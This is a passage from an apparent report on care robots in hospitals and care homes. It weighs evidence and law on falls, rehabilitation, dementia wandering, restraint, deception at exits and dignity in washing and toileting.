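On an acute ward, physical safety mostly means preventing falls and keeping drips, drains and stitches in place. A robot can alert a nurse when it notices a patient getting up, but the alert only helps if the nurse can arrive in time, and the evidence on bed alarms is discouraging. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) encouraged bed alarm use on some of 16 nursing units at an American hospital, in a trial covering more than 27,000 inpatients. Alarm use rose steeply, but falls did not decline significantly.

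Teaching has worked better for some patients. Terry Haines and colleagues (2011) gave older hospital patients written and video material about falls, with bedside follow-up from a health professional. Compared with usual care, this roughly halved the rate of falls among patients who could think clearly, but not among those with cognitive impairment. For patients who can think clearly, the evidence would better support a robot that helped them remember to ask before getting up than one that raised an alarm, although neither trial involved robots.

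A robot could also prevent falls by discouraging patients from getting up, but hospital patients already tend to spend too much time in bed. Cynthia Brown and colleagues (2009) fitted movement sensors to 45 older men in hospital and found that they spent 83% of their stay lying down. On most days, then, a robot on an acute ward should work with a nurse to help patients get up safely.

Drips often fail even without robots. Claire Rickard and colleagues (2018) compared ways of securing a drip in the arm in about 1,700 adults, and around 40% of the drips came out or became blocked, inflamed or infected. A dressing robot that detects a snag only at 35 newtons could pull a drip out long before reaching that force. Nurses usually pass the fluid bag through the sleeve first and dress that arm before the other. A robot would need to identify the arm with the drip and use a much lower force limit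 there. Near a fresh wound, it may be best for the robot not to touch the patient at all.

### Straining and wobbling in rehabilitation

A patient who is relearning to walk needs to make mistakes. Antoinette Domingo and Daniel Ferris (2009) had healthy people practise walking on a narrow beam mounted on a treadmill. Some wore a hip belt with springs that pulled them back towards the centre, and they stepped off less often during practice. But when everyone later walked without help, those who had practised unassisted had improved more, because the springs had prevented the wobbles people learn from.

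T. George Hornby and colleagues (2008) found something similar in people who had had strokes. They compared a robot that guided patients' legs through a regular walking pattern with therapists who helped only as much as needed. All 48 people who completed the training could already walk when it began, and those who trained with therapists gained more walking speed.

Too little help can also be a mistake, because a patient who can't stand gets no practice from being left alone. Jan Mehrholz and colleagues (2020) combined 62 trials with 2,440 stroke patients and found that adding machine-assisted walking to physiotherapy made people more likely to walk independently. The benefit was greatest in the first three months after a stroke and for those who could not yet walk.

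Therapists can therefore set many rehabilitation robots to different levels of assistance. A robot may move a limp limb for the patient, help when she falls behind, leave her to do the movement herself or push against her to make it harder. For the middle course, known as "assist as needed", Jeremy Emken and colleagues (2007) developed a controller that can be written in simplified form as:

Fₙ₊₁ = f × Fₙ + g × eₙ

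Fₙ is the robot's help on step n, and eₙ is how far the patient's leg was from its target. g sets how strongly the robot reacts to that error, and f, a number below 1, makes the help fade. Suppose f is 0.9 and g is 20 newtons per metre. If the patient keeps missing by 5 cm, the help settles at 10 newtons. Once she stops missing, it drops to 9 newtons, then 8.1, and is below 5 newtons after seven steps. If f were 1, the help would never fade, and she could let the robot do the work indefinitely. The researchers concluded that the robot has to withdraw its help faster than the patient adapts to it.

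A rehabilitation robot's hard safety limits should still hold as it gradually gives the patient less help. A harness that catches a patient after she has lost her balance lets her wobble without hitting the floor, and a good safety requirement would specify how late it may tighten. The same threshold would be dangerous on an acute ward for a patient who is faint after surgery.

### Infection and equipment in intensive care

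In intensive care, a robot may harm patients without touching them, by carrying bacteria from room to room. Susan Huang and colleagues (2006) studied eight American intensive care units and found that patients were somewhat more likely to pick up resistant bacteria if the room's previous occupant had carried them. For MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, 3.9% of these patients picked it up, compared with 2.9% of other patients. Bacteria evidently remain on the surfaces around the bed after a patient leaves. A robot that moves between rooms therefore needs a smooth shell that withstands disinfectant, and it needs to be cleaned between patients. A soft, furry cover that comforts someone in a care home would be a hazard in intensive care.

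Radio signals are another risk. Remko van der Togt and colleagues (2008) held radio-frequency identification equipment, which hospitals use to track supplies, near 41 medical devices that were not connected to patients. In 123 tests they recorded 34 cases of interference and classed 22 of them as hazardous; some affected ventilators and syringe pumps. The devices are old, but a hospital should still test a robot's radios beside its own equipment. The robot needs a wider margin around cables and tubes than around furniture, because catching a ventilator hose in a wheel can do more harm than bumping into a chair.

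The lesson from rehabilitation doesn't apply directly to patients on ventilators either. In the TEAM trial (2022), 750 adults on ventilators received either usual care or earlier and more active movement. The early-movement group had no more days alive and out of hospital than the usual-care group, and 9.2% had an adverse event thought to be caused by mobilisation, compared with 4.1% under usual care. Usual care already included some movement, so the trial doesn't support keeping patients still, but a robot built to get them moving more actively would need its own evidence.

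### Known injuries

The clearest record of injuries from care robots is for machines that help patients practise walking. Jule Bessler and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, with 985 participants in total, and found adverse events in 18 of the studies. Patients had at least 169 device-related problems, most often sore or damaged skin where cuffs and harnesses rubbed. Muscle and joint problems were the next most common, probably because the robot's joints did not line up with the patient's. Many reports were too incomplete to show how serious the injuries were.

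There is much less public evidence for other care robots. The FDA collects reports of injuries from medical devices, so a delivery robot that knocked over a visitor would not normally appear there. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, but that standards lag behind the technology. In an anecdote from outside care, Mint's opinion column *All alone with a robot* (2026) describes a humanoid at a Beijing conference that lost its connection, fell on its back and kept jerking until staff pinned it down and switched it off. Nobody can work out an injury rate from such cases, and a low number of published accidents may only mean that few of these robots are in use.

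### Dignity of risk and the duty of care

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with learning disabilities, argued that there is dignity in taking ordinary risks. People who are never allowed to travel alone or try a difficult job do not find out what they can do, and they learn that others think them incapable. The phrase "dignity of risk" is now also used in the care of older people. On this view, a robot that prevents every stumble harms the patient because she grows weaker and loses a say in her own life.

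The objection is that hospitals and care homes have a duty of care. They must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and many patients are there because they cannot protect themselves. Someone who has just had a stroke may not notice that her left leg is weak. A broken hip could also restrict her freedom far more than a robot that walks beside her against her wishes. A home with too few staff to supervise anyone can also use "dignity" as an excuse.

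Reasonable care doesn't require removing all risk. In a 2007 English case about a vulnerable woman's right to see her long-term partner, the judge, James Munby, asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" An adult who understands the danger should usually decide how much risk to take with her own body. If she lacks capacity, those deciding for her should still consider her happiness and weigh the risk against what she would lose by avoiding it.

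The dignity of risk argument applies only to risks that come with something the patient wants to do. She may accept the chance of falling on her way to the window, but she gains nothing from a faulty brake, and her consent to the walk doesn't cover it. Manufacturers should not be able to use the argument to excuse a loose force limit.

Staff also have their own reasons to be cautious. A fall leads to an incident form and perhaps a complaint, but nobody reports the muscle a patient loses because a robot kept telling her to sit down. If ward staff alone choose the robot's settings, the robot will probably be too protective. Writing down what the patient, her therapist and a nurse have agreed, in terms the robot can follow, would help. For example, they might agree that she walks to the window by herself with her frame, while the robot stays two metres behind and calls someone if she asks or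 ends up on the floor.

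## Wandering and safety on dementia wards

A patient on a rehabilitation unit can agree with her therapist how far she may walk alone, but a patient with dementia may forget such an agreement by evening. Staff on dementia wards often can't tell where a patient is walking to. They call much of this walking "wandering" and try to prevent it.

### How common wandering is, and why people do it

Estimates of how many people with dementia wander vary widely. *Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) for Elderly Wandering Behavior* quotes earlier figures of 17.4% and 63% for people living in the community, and 50% for people with severe dementia. According to the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, six in ten people with dementia will wander at least once. The estimates probably vary partly because "wandering" covers both getting lost once and pacing every night.

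The causes of wandering are poorly understood. The eNightLog paper mentions trouble with spatial memory, disturbed sleep, noise, needing the toilet and looking for a familiar place or person. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Person-centred approach for patients with dementia* advises staff to assume that patients who get up have a purpose, even if they can't put it into words. They may be in pain, constipated, hungry, lonely, frightened or bored. Habit matters too. A retired baker may get up at three because he did so for forty years.

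Staff can treat some of these causes, such as pain. Bettina Husebo and colleagues (2011) studied 352 agitated residents with dementia in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. Some units followed a stepwise plan for treating pain that started with paracetamol, and the others continued usual care. After eight weeks, agitation scores were about 17% lower with the plan. The scale covers much more than walking, but a robot that coaxes a resident in pain back to bed leaves the pain untreated.

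People who wander fall more often, and the eNightLog paper puts their risk of a fracture at double that of others. They also spend more time on their feet, so keeping them in a chair would not necessarily halve their fractures. Getting lost is less common but can be fatal. Meredeth Rowe and Vikki Bennett (2003) collected newspaper reports of 93 people with dementia who died after getting lost. Many died of exposure, often in secluded places near where they were last seen.

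Walking also has benefits. Susan McCurry and colleagues (2011) assigned 132 people with Alzheimer's disease who lived at home to daily walking, bright light, both or neither. After two months, all three treated groups spent less time awake at night than the untreated group, but the benefit was gone by six months. Christine Williams and Ruth Tappen (2007) compared three activities in 90 nursing home residents with Alzheimer's disease, and found that those who did varied exercises were in a better mood than those who only walked or only talked with someone. Both trials tested planned exercise, so they don't show that walking alone at night is beneficial.

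### The argument over the word

Jan Dewing argued in 2006 that carers should see wandering as natural and often good. Clinicians who prefer the term "walking with purpose" object that "wandering" makes the walking sound pointless, which encourages staff to stop patients instead of finding out what they want.

The newer phrase can imply a purpose where there is none. Some antipsychotic drugs cause an inner restlessness that makes people pace, and a patient with this side effect needs a doctor to review her medicine, whatever the pacing is called. Researchers also need a term for the behaviour they count. Donna Algase and colleagues (2007) defined wandering without reference to purpose. They used how the person moves, for example in laps, back and forth or at random, and whether the walking is frequent, oddly timed or disoriented.

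A robot can avoid the dispute by recording what it detected, such as "walked to the exit at 02:10 and tried the handle", which is more useful to a nurse than either label.

### Three meanings of safety

Alzheimer Europe's *Ethical dilemmas faced by health and social care professionals providing dementia care* (2015) includes a training scenario about Mrs Grey, an 87-year-old widow who often got lost on night walks around her neighbourhood. After moving to a dementia unit, she withdrew from the other residents. She now spends most of the day in her room, which has upset her body clock. Whether the unit has made her safe depends on which norm staff derive from the value of safety.

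If safety means keeping people inside, the norm is that nobody leaves the unit alone, so the robot stays near the exit and tries to turn people back. It does not respond to a man who paces the far corridor until his feet blister. Under this norm, Mrs Grey's case would count as a success.

If safety means protecting people while they walk, the norm is that nobody falls, gets cold or gets lost. The robot lights the floor, checks whether the person is wearing shoes and walking steadily, and calls someone when the person tires. An exit matters only if it leads somewhere unsafe. A walled garden on a June afternoon may need no response, but an icy car park does, so the robot needs information about where each door leads and the weather outside.

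If safety means meeting the need that leads a patient to wander, the robot has to find out what that need is. It might ask her, check when she last ate or used the toilet, see whether a painkiller is due, and fetch someone who can help. It can start long before she reaches a door. But there are some needs no one on the ward can meet, such as a 90-year-old woman's wish to go home to her mother.

A ward can combine all three aims. It is usually best to start with the need behind the walking, because meeting it may end the walk without any restriction. Protecting people while they walk should set the limits. Keeping people inside is justified only at exits that lead to real danger. It is also the easiest aim to measure, but a manager who judges the robot by the number of escapes will end up with one that puts keeping people inside first.

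### Restraint and deprivation of liberty in England and Wales

Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer restrains someone who lacks capacity by using or threatening force to do something she resists, or by restricting her freedom of movement, whether or not she resists. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A care home that uses a robot to bar a doorway therefore restrains a patient even if she turns away without resisting.

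A deprivation of liberty is more serious than a restriction and requires formal authorisation. In care homes and hospitals, the local authority usually grants this through the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS). From 2014, under the "acid test" in the Supreme Court's *Cheshire West* decision, a person was deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Many patients on locked dementia wards met this test even if they were content. The British Geriatrics Society's *Commentary on the 2026 Supreme Court decision to redefine deprivation of liberty* reports that care homes and hospitals made 364,900 requests for authorisation in 2024/25, and that only 21% were completed within the 21-day limit.

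On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. An assessor must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, their purpose, how staff carry them out, the normality of the setting and the person's own attitude. No single factor is decisive. In difficult cases, the assessor compares the situation with confinement in a prison cell. A person who lacks capacity can still give "valid consent" to confinement if she has a basic awareness of how she lives and can communicate whether she is happy with it. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt.

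*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) quotes a passage from the judgment that gives locking a care home's doors, to stop people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the streets, as an example of a "fairly limited" restriction. But the health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists attempts to leave as a form of objection, and says that any objection points towards a deprivation of liberty. Locking the doors may therefore deprive a resident who tries to leave of her liberty, but not a resident who is content to stay.

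Early cases have not produced a clear rule. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes two young people with learning disabilities who lived behind locked external doors and could not go out alone. In July, a judge found that one of them, P, was "clearly" deprived of her liberty, because the evidence about her views was too unclear to show consent. In September, another judge found that AR, a man of 25 with round-the-clock supervision, was not deprived of his. One of the judge's reasons, set out in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), was that AR's movements would need to be controlled wherever he lived. The same could be said of many people with advanced dementia, who would have little protection if other judges reasoned this way.

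In a later care-home judgment, quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026), the judge placed the decisions so far on a spectrum. It runs from people who are happy where they live to people who object strongly to a secure unit. People whose objections come and go are in between, and many dementia patients will probably belong there.

The Supreme Court also said that a patient in hospital for treatment is not ordinarily deprived of liberty if staff stop her leaving for her own protection while medication has left her confused. *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reports a case about planned sedation before surgery in which the judge discussed this passage of the Supreme Court's judgment.

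Three charities involved in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported. The British Geriatrics Society is concerned that older people may lose safeguards simply because they don't object. The care regulator CQC stressed that the duties to act in a person's best interests remain. Valid consent to confinement is also not consent to care or treatment. Ministers promised more guidance for autumn 2026 but announced no plans to change the law, according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*. Parliament passed a replacement for DoLS in 2019, but no government has put it into effect.

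The new test gives a robot's records legal importance. If a resident heads for the door six times a night and a robot distracts her each time, the day staff may see only that she is calm and conclude that she accepts living there. The court said that sedatives matter to the assessment when they can suppress objections, and the same reasoning should apply to a robot that distracts residents effectively. The robot should record every attempt to leave, and someone independent of the ward should be able to read the record.

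### American rules on restraints and alarms

Federal rules prohibit US nursing homes that receive Medicare or Medicaid money from restraining residents for discipline or convenience. If a medical symptom requires restraint, the home must use the least restrictive method for the shortest time. Federal guidance defines a physical restraint as a method or device, attached to or next to the body, that restricts movement and that the resident can't easily remove.

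Under the guidance, a pad that sounds an alarm when a resident gets up from a bed or chair can count as a restraint if she becomes afraid to move in case she sets it off. A robot that says "Please sit down, Margaret" whenever Margaret stands up could have the same effect. Homes may use wrist or ankle tags that set off an alarm at an exit, but not as a substitute for supervision. Separate guidance on involuntary seclusion applies to locked units.

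The same federal rules require enough supervision to prevent accidents, and inspectors can penalise a home when a resident leaves unnoticed, which gives staff another reason to be cautious.

### From noticing to blocking

A robot can respond to a walking patient in seven ways, listed here roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Response | What the robot must sense | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Is it restraint? |
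|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That someone is up, and where she is heading | Some loss of privacy | Nobody knows she needs help | No, if it makes no sound |
| Greet | Who she is, and whether she can see and hear the robot | It startles her or wakes others | She walks on alone | No |
| Ask | Her answer, including gestures | It pesters someone stretching her legs | Her need goes unmet | No, if she can ignore it |
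| Accompany | Her pace and balance, and obstacles | She feels followed | She falls unseen | No, if it does not steer her |
| Redirect | Her aim and her mood | It leads her away from the toilet | She reaches a dangerous exit | Possibly, if it persists until she gives up |
| Alert staff | A danger or need it can't deal with | It takes a nurse from another patient | Help arrives late or never | Not in itself, but the nurse's response may be |
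| Block | Who she is, whether staff may lawfully stop her, and the danger outside | It traps a visitor or a patient entitled to leave | She reaches the road | Yes in England and Wales; possibly under US rules |

The simplest sensors can detect that somebody has moved, but not why. *Intelligent Sensing Technologies for the Diagnosis, Monitoring and Therapy of Alzheimer's Disease* describes magnetic switches on doors, pressure mats in beds and chairs, and tags on household objects.

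Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if dangerous walks are rare. Suppose that the 20 patients on a ward get up 40 times a night between them, and that one of these walks ends at the exit. A detector catches 95% of such walks and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The share of its alerts that are real is:

0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.10 × 39) ≈ 0.20

Four out of five alerts are false. Over 30 nights, staff would answer about 117 false alarms, and the detector would still miss one or two people. Nurses who repeatedly walk to the exit for false alarms will probably respond more slowly to later alerts.

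The robot therefore needs a different threshold for each response. If acting wrongly costs F and failing to act when needed costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the patient needs it satisfies:

p > F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary greeting does 1 unit of harm and leaving someone in need ungreeted does 19, the robot should greet anyone with more than a 5% chance of needing it. For blocking someone's way, the threshold rises to 50% if blocking a person wrongly is as bad as failing to block someone who needs to be stopped. These numbers are as disputable as any other scores for values, but they show why a single "wandering alarm" setting can't suit every response.

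A robot that asks a patient a question needs a rule for what to do if she doesn't answer. *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) describes a small robot that went to investigate when household sensors detected unusual activity, and asked whether it should call the emergency services. If the person said no, it went back to its place. If she said yes or didn't answer, it announced that it had called for help. Treating silence as a yes is sensible after a fall, but a woman with dementia who is standing at a door may be silent because she didn't understand the question, and she probably needs a nurse rather than an ambulance. The robot was also only 42 cm tall, so somebody could trip over it at night.

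Accompanying a wandering patient is arguably the best way for a robot to serve both freedom and safety, but it is difficult. The robot has to match an uneven pace without crowding the patient, and most robots can't catch a person who falls. Their main contribution is detecting the fall immediately. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) reports that 78% of older people who fall need help getting up, and that staff shortages at night and at weekends can delay that help. Malinsky works for the company Vigorous Mind.

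Care staff already redirect residents who wander. In *Opportunities to use robots to alleviate behavioral disturbances of nursing home residents*, researchers observed staff inviting residents who lingered at the exit to join the others in the living room, or offering tired walkers a seat with a sandwich or a drink. They suggest that robots could use the same strategies. The offer of a seat works because staff have noticed that the resident is tired. If a robot made the same offer every ten minutes, it would annoy residents who weren't tired and prompt them to leave.

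Alerting staff comes late in the list, but a silent message to a nurse's phone restricts the patient less than trying to change her mind. At a dangerous exit, the robot should send the message first, then talk to the patient while the nurse is on the way. Only the building and the staff should block her way, because a patient who pushes against a heavy robot may fall, and a robot parked in a fire exit endangers everyone on the ward.

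### Evidence on alarms, tracking and disguised exits

The most encouraging trial of alarms took place in private homes. Rowe and colleagues (2009) studied 53 people with dementia and gave some of them a night-time system that alerted carers when the person left bed and showed where they went. Over a year, people with the system were about 85% less likely than those without it to injure themselves or leave home unattended. Few such accidents occur in a trial this small, so the true effect could be much smaller. A smaller pilot, listed in *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, fitted lights, reminders and alarms in the homes of five people who wandered, and measured exits and carers' sleep over 12 weeks.

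These systems depend on a carer who sleeps a few metres away and watches one person, whereas a night nurse may have 20 patients. The hospital trial of bed alarms found that they did not significantly reduce accidents. A broader British trial, ATTILA, gave 495 people with dementia living at home either a full package of assistive technology or a basic one. The full package did not significantly delay the move into residential care.

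Tracking devices can shorten a search, but they don't prevent anyone from leaving. Tone Øderud and colleagues (2015) followed more than 200 people in Norway who carried GPS trackers, and reported that many could keep walking outdoors on their own. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have come home safely without a tracker. A tracker also doesn't protect people from traffic, and it is useful only if someone notices that the person has gone.

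Disguised exits rely on the patient not recognising a door. Joan Dickinson and colleagues (1995) used matching cloth to cover the bar that opened an emergency door on a dementia unit, and residents opened the door 96% less often. The study was very small and tested only one door. J. D. Price and colleagues (2001) looked for controlled trials of such barriers for a Cochrane review but found none good enough to include. A disguise may also frustrate someone who remembers the door, and it can slow an evacuation.

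Changing what attracts people to the exit may be gentler. In *Designing an interactive intervention to unconsciously steer residents*, Aakster (2017) studied a Dutch dementia home where residents kept coming to the exit intending to leave. Observations suggested that they were drawn by the contrast in light, the activity around the receptionist and an interior that narrowed towards the door. Moving the receptionist's desk would be cheaper than buying a robot. Steering people without their knowledge still needs to be justified, even if nobody touches or lies to them.

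No published trial seems to have tested whether a robot at an exit reduces escapes, injuries or distress. *Applications and Outcomes of Internet of Things for Patients with Alzheimer's Disease/Dementia* says that robots can return a wandering patient to bed, but it cites only one earlier work. Returning someone to bed is also a doubtful measure of success if she got up to find the toilet.

The closest design is a humanoid "doorman" by TU Delft students, described in *a. Prototype* (2022). The robot talks to people who approach a care home's exit, plays music and calls a carer if necessary. It recognises three reasons for leaving: to take a walk, go to the supermarket or go to the office. It can suggest the living room, a puzzle or a coffee, but not a walk. A man who wants one therefore has to settle for a puzzle, although taking him round the garden would meet his need.

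Robot pets provide some indirect evidence. McKnight's Senior Living reported on 920 interactions with PARO, a robotic seal, in memory-care units. Staff recorded a calming effect in 73% of cases of wandering, but people who pace often stop by themselves, so without a comparison group, this figure doesn't show that PARO calmed them. In an Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2018), 175 residents wore activity sensors, and step counts fell more among those given PARO than among those receiving usual care. Fewer steps may mean that residents were calmer, or that people who needed exercise were sitting with the robot instead.

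Better evidence may come from private homes, where the University of New Hampshire is testing a robot for people with dementia (UNH, 2026). It expects the pilot studies to end early in 2027 and plans a larger randomised trial afterwards. Even good results from homes would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform on a locked ward at night.

### "The bus is late"

A care home in Düsseldorf put up a fake bus stop outside its door. A resident who is determined to go home can wait on the bench there. A staff member then comes out, tells her the bus is late and invites her in for coffee, and by then she may have forgotten why she wanted to leave.

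The best argument for the fiction is that it avoids the harm the alternatives can do. Telling a woman of 90 that her mother is dead may make her grieve as if for the first time, and she may ask again an hour later. Arguing with her or holding her back can end in a struggle. Ian James and colleagues (2006) surveyed 112 care staff, and nearly all said they had lied to residents. Anna Day and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with dementia, who could accept a lie told in the person's best interests but were more troubled by it if the person was likely to realise they were being lied to.

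Critics reply that memory in dementia is uneven. A patient may forget the conversation but still feel that staff are dishonest with her, and then refuse her tablets from the nurse who lied to her. Lying is also convenient, so staff may stop looking for the reason she wants to go home, such as a painful hip that coffee won't help for long.

The Supreme Court's ruling gives a further reason for caution, because valid consent depends on a basic awareness of how one lives. A woman who sits quietly because she expects a bus has not accepted living on the ward, but an assessor who doesn't know about the bus story may think she has.

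Lying to residents is in some respects a worse problem when a robot does it. A nurse chooses her words for one resident on one evening and can stop if the resident looks doubtful. A robot might tell the same story every night to everyone who comes near the door, including a man with a clear mind who is waiting for his son. If patients learn that the robot lies, they may also doubt the people who put it there. However, a robot doesn't tire when it has to answer the same question repeatedly, so it has less need than a hurried carer to end the conversation with a lie.

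Most redirection doesn't need a lie. At night, the robot can truthfully tell a resident that no buses are running and offer her tea. If she asks for her mother, it can ask what her mother was like. Leaving her belief uncorrected is still mildly deceptive, but the question acknowledges that she misses her mother. In *Problem Scenario*, a student project from TU Delft, the robot instead uses music and other cues to remind people of their present situation when their reason for leaving belongs to the past. For a man trying to get to an office he left 20 years ago, that reminder could be as painful as being corrected.

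In 2016, an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, recommended that carers start as close to the truth as possible and move away from it only when it causes distress. Machines have difficulty judging whether the truth is causing distress, so it is reasonable to forbid robots to state falsehoods. If only a lie will stop a patient from walking out onto a dark road, a nurse who knows the patient should tell it and record it.

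### A patient at the exit at three in the morning

The following rules are illustrations, not clinical guidance. In each case, the robot finds a patient standing at the ward's exit at 3 a.m. The building controls the lock, and the robot never stands in the doorway.

| Ward | When a patient is at the exit | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia ward | Silently message the nurse, greet the patient by name, ask what she needs and offer to walk with her to the toilet or the kitchen | She pushes at the door or becomes distressed; then move back two metres, stop making suggestions and call the nurse urgently |
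| Surgical ward | Call the nurse at once, ask the patient to wait and point out a chair | A nurse has recorded on this shift that she may leave the ward alone; then ask where she is going and tell the nurse |
| Rehabilitation unit | Greet the patient, light the way and ask when she expects to be back; tell the nurse if she is late | Her plan says that she needs someone beside her; then ask her to wait and call that person |

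Suppose the patient heading for the exit at three in the morning is the retired baker. According to the robot's notes, he gets up at this hour and likes to be useful. The robot tells him truthfully that the kitchen is open and goes there with him, and the nurse who got the message makes him toast and asks about his knee. If he heads for the exit again at four, the robot records both visits. If this became a pattern, staff would have reason to ask whether he objects to living there, and perhaps to give him something to do at that hour.

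The surgical patient may look much calmer than the baker but be in more danger. If she had her operation yesterday and thinks she is at a railway station, she may have delirium and need a doctor that night, and a friendly chat would delay that. If she is fully lucid and wants to go home, a nurse can explain the risks and ask her to stay. But an adult with capacity is generally free to leave, so the robot's request to wait must not sound like an order.

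On the rehabilitation unit, the patient may be practising his walk to the vending machine while the corridor is empty. The robot asks when he will be back instead of calling a nurse every time, so he has a say in how long it waits before telling anyone.

All three rules fail if nobody answers the call, so each needs a second person to contact and a time limit. The robot must also be able to tell patients from cleaners and visitors. The ward is only a rough guide to what a patient needs. A woman with dementia who breaks her hip will spend some nights on a surgical ward. If she gets up, the robot there should call the nurse at once, as it would for anyone on that ward, but it should also use her notes, which record that she is usually looking for the toilet at that hour.

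## Dignity in washing, dressing and monitoring

A woman who gets up at night needs to reach the toilet safely, but she may care just as much about who sees her there. Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke, went to court because her council would no longer pay for a night-time carer and offered her incontinence pads instead, although she was not incontinent. She lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2011. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes her as saying that living with dignity meant going to bed knowing she had help to get to the toilet.

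Suppose a robot could lift a patient out of bed, take her to the bathroom and watch her through a camera in case she fell. Whether it would protect her dignity depends partly on what dignity means.

### Three accounts of dignity

On one account, dignity is a worth that every person has equally and cannot lose. German writers call it *Menschenwürde*, and people often use it to justify human rights. A hospital can still fail to respect it, for example by letting a machine handle patients more roughly if they won't remember. This account doesn't settle whether a robot or a nurse should help Ms McDonald, because either could treat her as an object.

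On another account, dignity is a person's standing in her own eyes and in the eyes of others, and other people can damage it. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) call this "social dignity" in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* and divide it into self-respect and the respect others show. Adults normally use the toilet alone, so even a kind nurse's presence can hurt a patient's self-respect. Felber and colleagues therefore think a robot might be a better helper than a nurse, because the patient would be using a tool.

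Amanda Sharkey prefers a third account, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including bodily health, free movement, play and affiliation (living with others and being treated as their equal), and argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of each. A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may decline. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, pads would keep Ms McDonald's bed dry but would not let her choose to use the toilet.

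| Account | What the night-time robot must do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Worth nobody can lose | Take equal care with someone who cannot speak or complain | Move her as if she were an object |
| Standing in others' eyes | Leave her behind a closed door once she is safely seated | Send pictures of her to anyone, or carry her like a baby |
| Capabilities | Come when she wants to go, and let her ask for a person instead | Give people a reason to stop visiting |

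Sharkey acknowledges that Nussbaum's list of capabilities leaves out privacy, which reports on dignity in care always seem to mention. She derives it from the part of affiliation that concerns self-respect and freedom from humiliation. The list also gives education the same weight as health, although some capabilities matter more late in life. Sharkey notes that Nussbaum accepts that when a person can have one capability only by losing another, capabilities that make others possible may take priority. Help with the toilet is a good candidate for priority, because someone who fears an accident may stop going out.

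The capabilities account is strongest where patients have stopped expecting anything better. A resident who has used the toilet with the door open for a year may tell an interviewer that she doesn't mind. Nussbaum calls such lowered expectations "adaptive preferences" and does not accept them as proof that all is well.

Leaving an unconscious man uncovered in a corridor is wrong, even though he can't make any choice for others to override. A care robot therefore needs an instruction to cover him, whether the reason is dignity or respect for persons. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that "dignity" means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, so medicine could do without the word. The man's case challenges the appeal to autonomy, but Macklin could reply that respect for persons covers it.

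### Washing, toileting and dressing

Sharkey describes hidden-camera footage, broadcast by the BBC in 2012, of carers washing Maria Worroll, a care home resident with Alzheimer's disease. The carers did not speak to her, pulled her about roughly and slapped her. A robot could easily wash her without speaking too, although it would not slap her in anger.

A robot should ask before it starts washing a patient, while the patient is still dressed and can easily say no. "Would you like to wash now or after breakfast?" gives the patient more choice than "Ready for your wash?" Before each touch, the robot should say what comes next, such as "I'm going to wash your left arm", and wait for the patient to agree with a word, a nod or an offered arm.

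A robot that washes a patient should uncover only the part it is washing. Philip Sloane and colleagues (2004) tested this kind of care with human carers, in a randomised trial of 73 nursing home residents with dementia who became agitated when bathed. Some had a shower adapted to their preferences. Others had a towel bath, in which a carer washes the resident in bed under warm, damp towels. Aggressive incidents fell by 53% with the adapted shower and 60% with the towel bath, but did not fall significantly in the control group. A robot that can't handle towels would provide only part of this benefit.

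If the patient refuses, in words or by pulling away, the robot should stop. However, stopping halfway through a wash leaves her wet and naked, and stopping when a sleeve snags may leave her half dressed. After stopping, the robot should therefore move back, leave a towel within her reach and call a carer she knows.

Patients should do what they can for themselves. Someone who can hold a flannel may want to wash her own face and between her legs and need help only with her back. This takes longer, and a nurse with seven more residents to wash may not have the time. A robot can wait while she washes, but only if its manager schedules enough time for each resident.

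*Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) repeats the complaint of a 92-year-old woman confined to bed: "Now they took my dignity, I have to wait to get my diapers changed." A toileting robot therefore needs a maximum response time as well as gentle hands. The paper also mentions carers who leave residents with dementia on the toilet with the door open while doing something else. A robot should close the door and wait outside, unless the patient cannot sit safely alone.

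### How the robot speaks

In Sharkey's opening scene, a robot brings an old woman her dinner, remarks on the weather and encourages her to eat it all up. To avoid talking down to her, a robot should use her title and surname until she invites it to do otherwise. It should not call her "dear", praise her for swallowing or ask whether "we" need the toilet. A related worry is that robot pets make adults look childish.

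There is some evidence that the tone staff use affects whether residents resist care. Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) analysed 80 video recordings of staff caring for 20 nursing home residents with dementia. The estimated probability of a resident resisting care was 55% after staff used baby talk and 26% after normal speech. Staff may also use baby talk more with residents who are already difficult, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Sharkey cautions that nobody knows whether a robot's politeness has much effect, since perhaps only people's behaviour matters.

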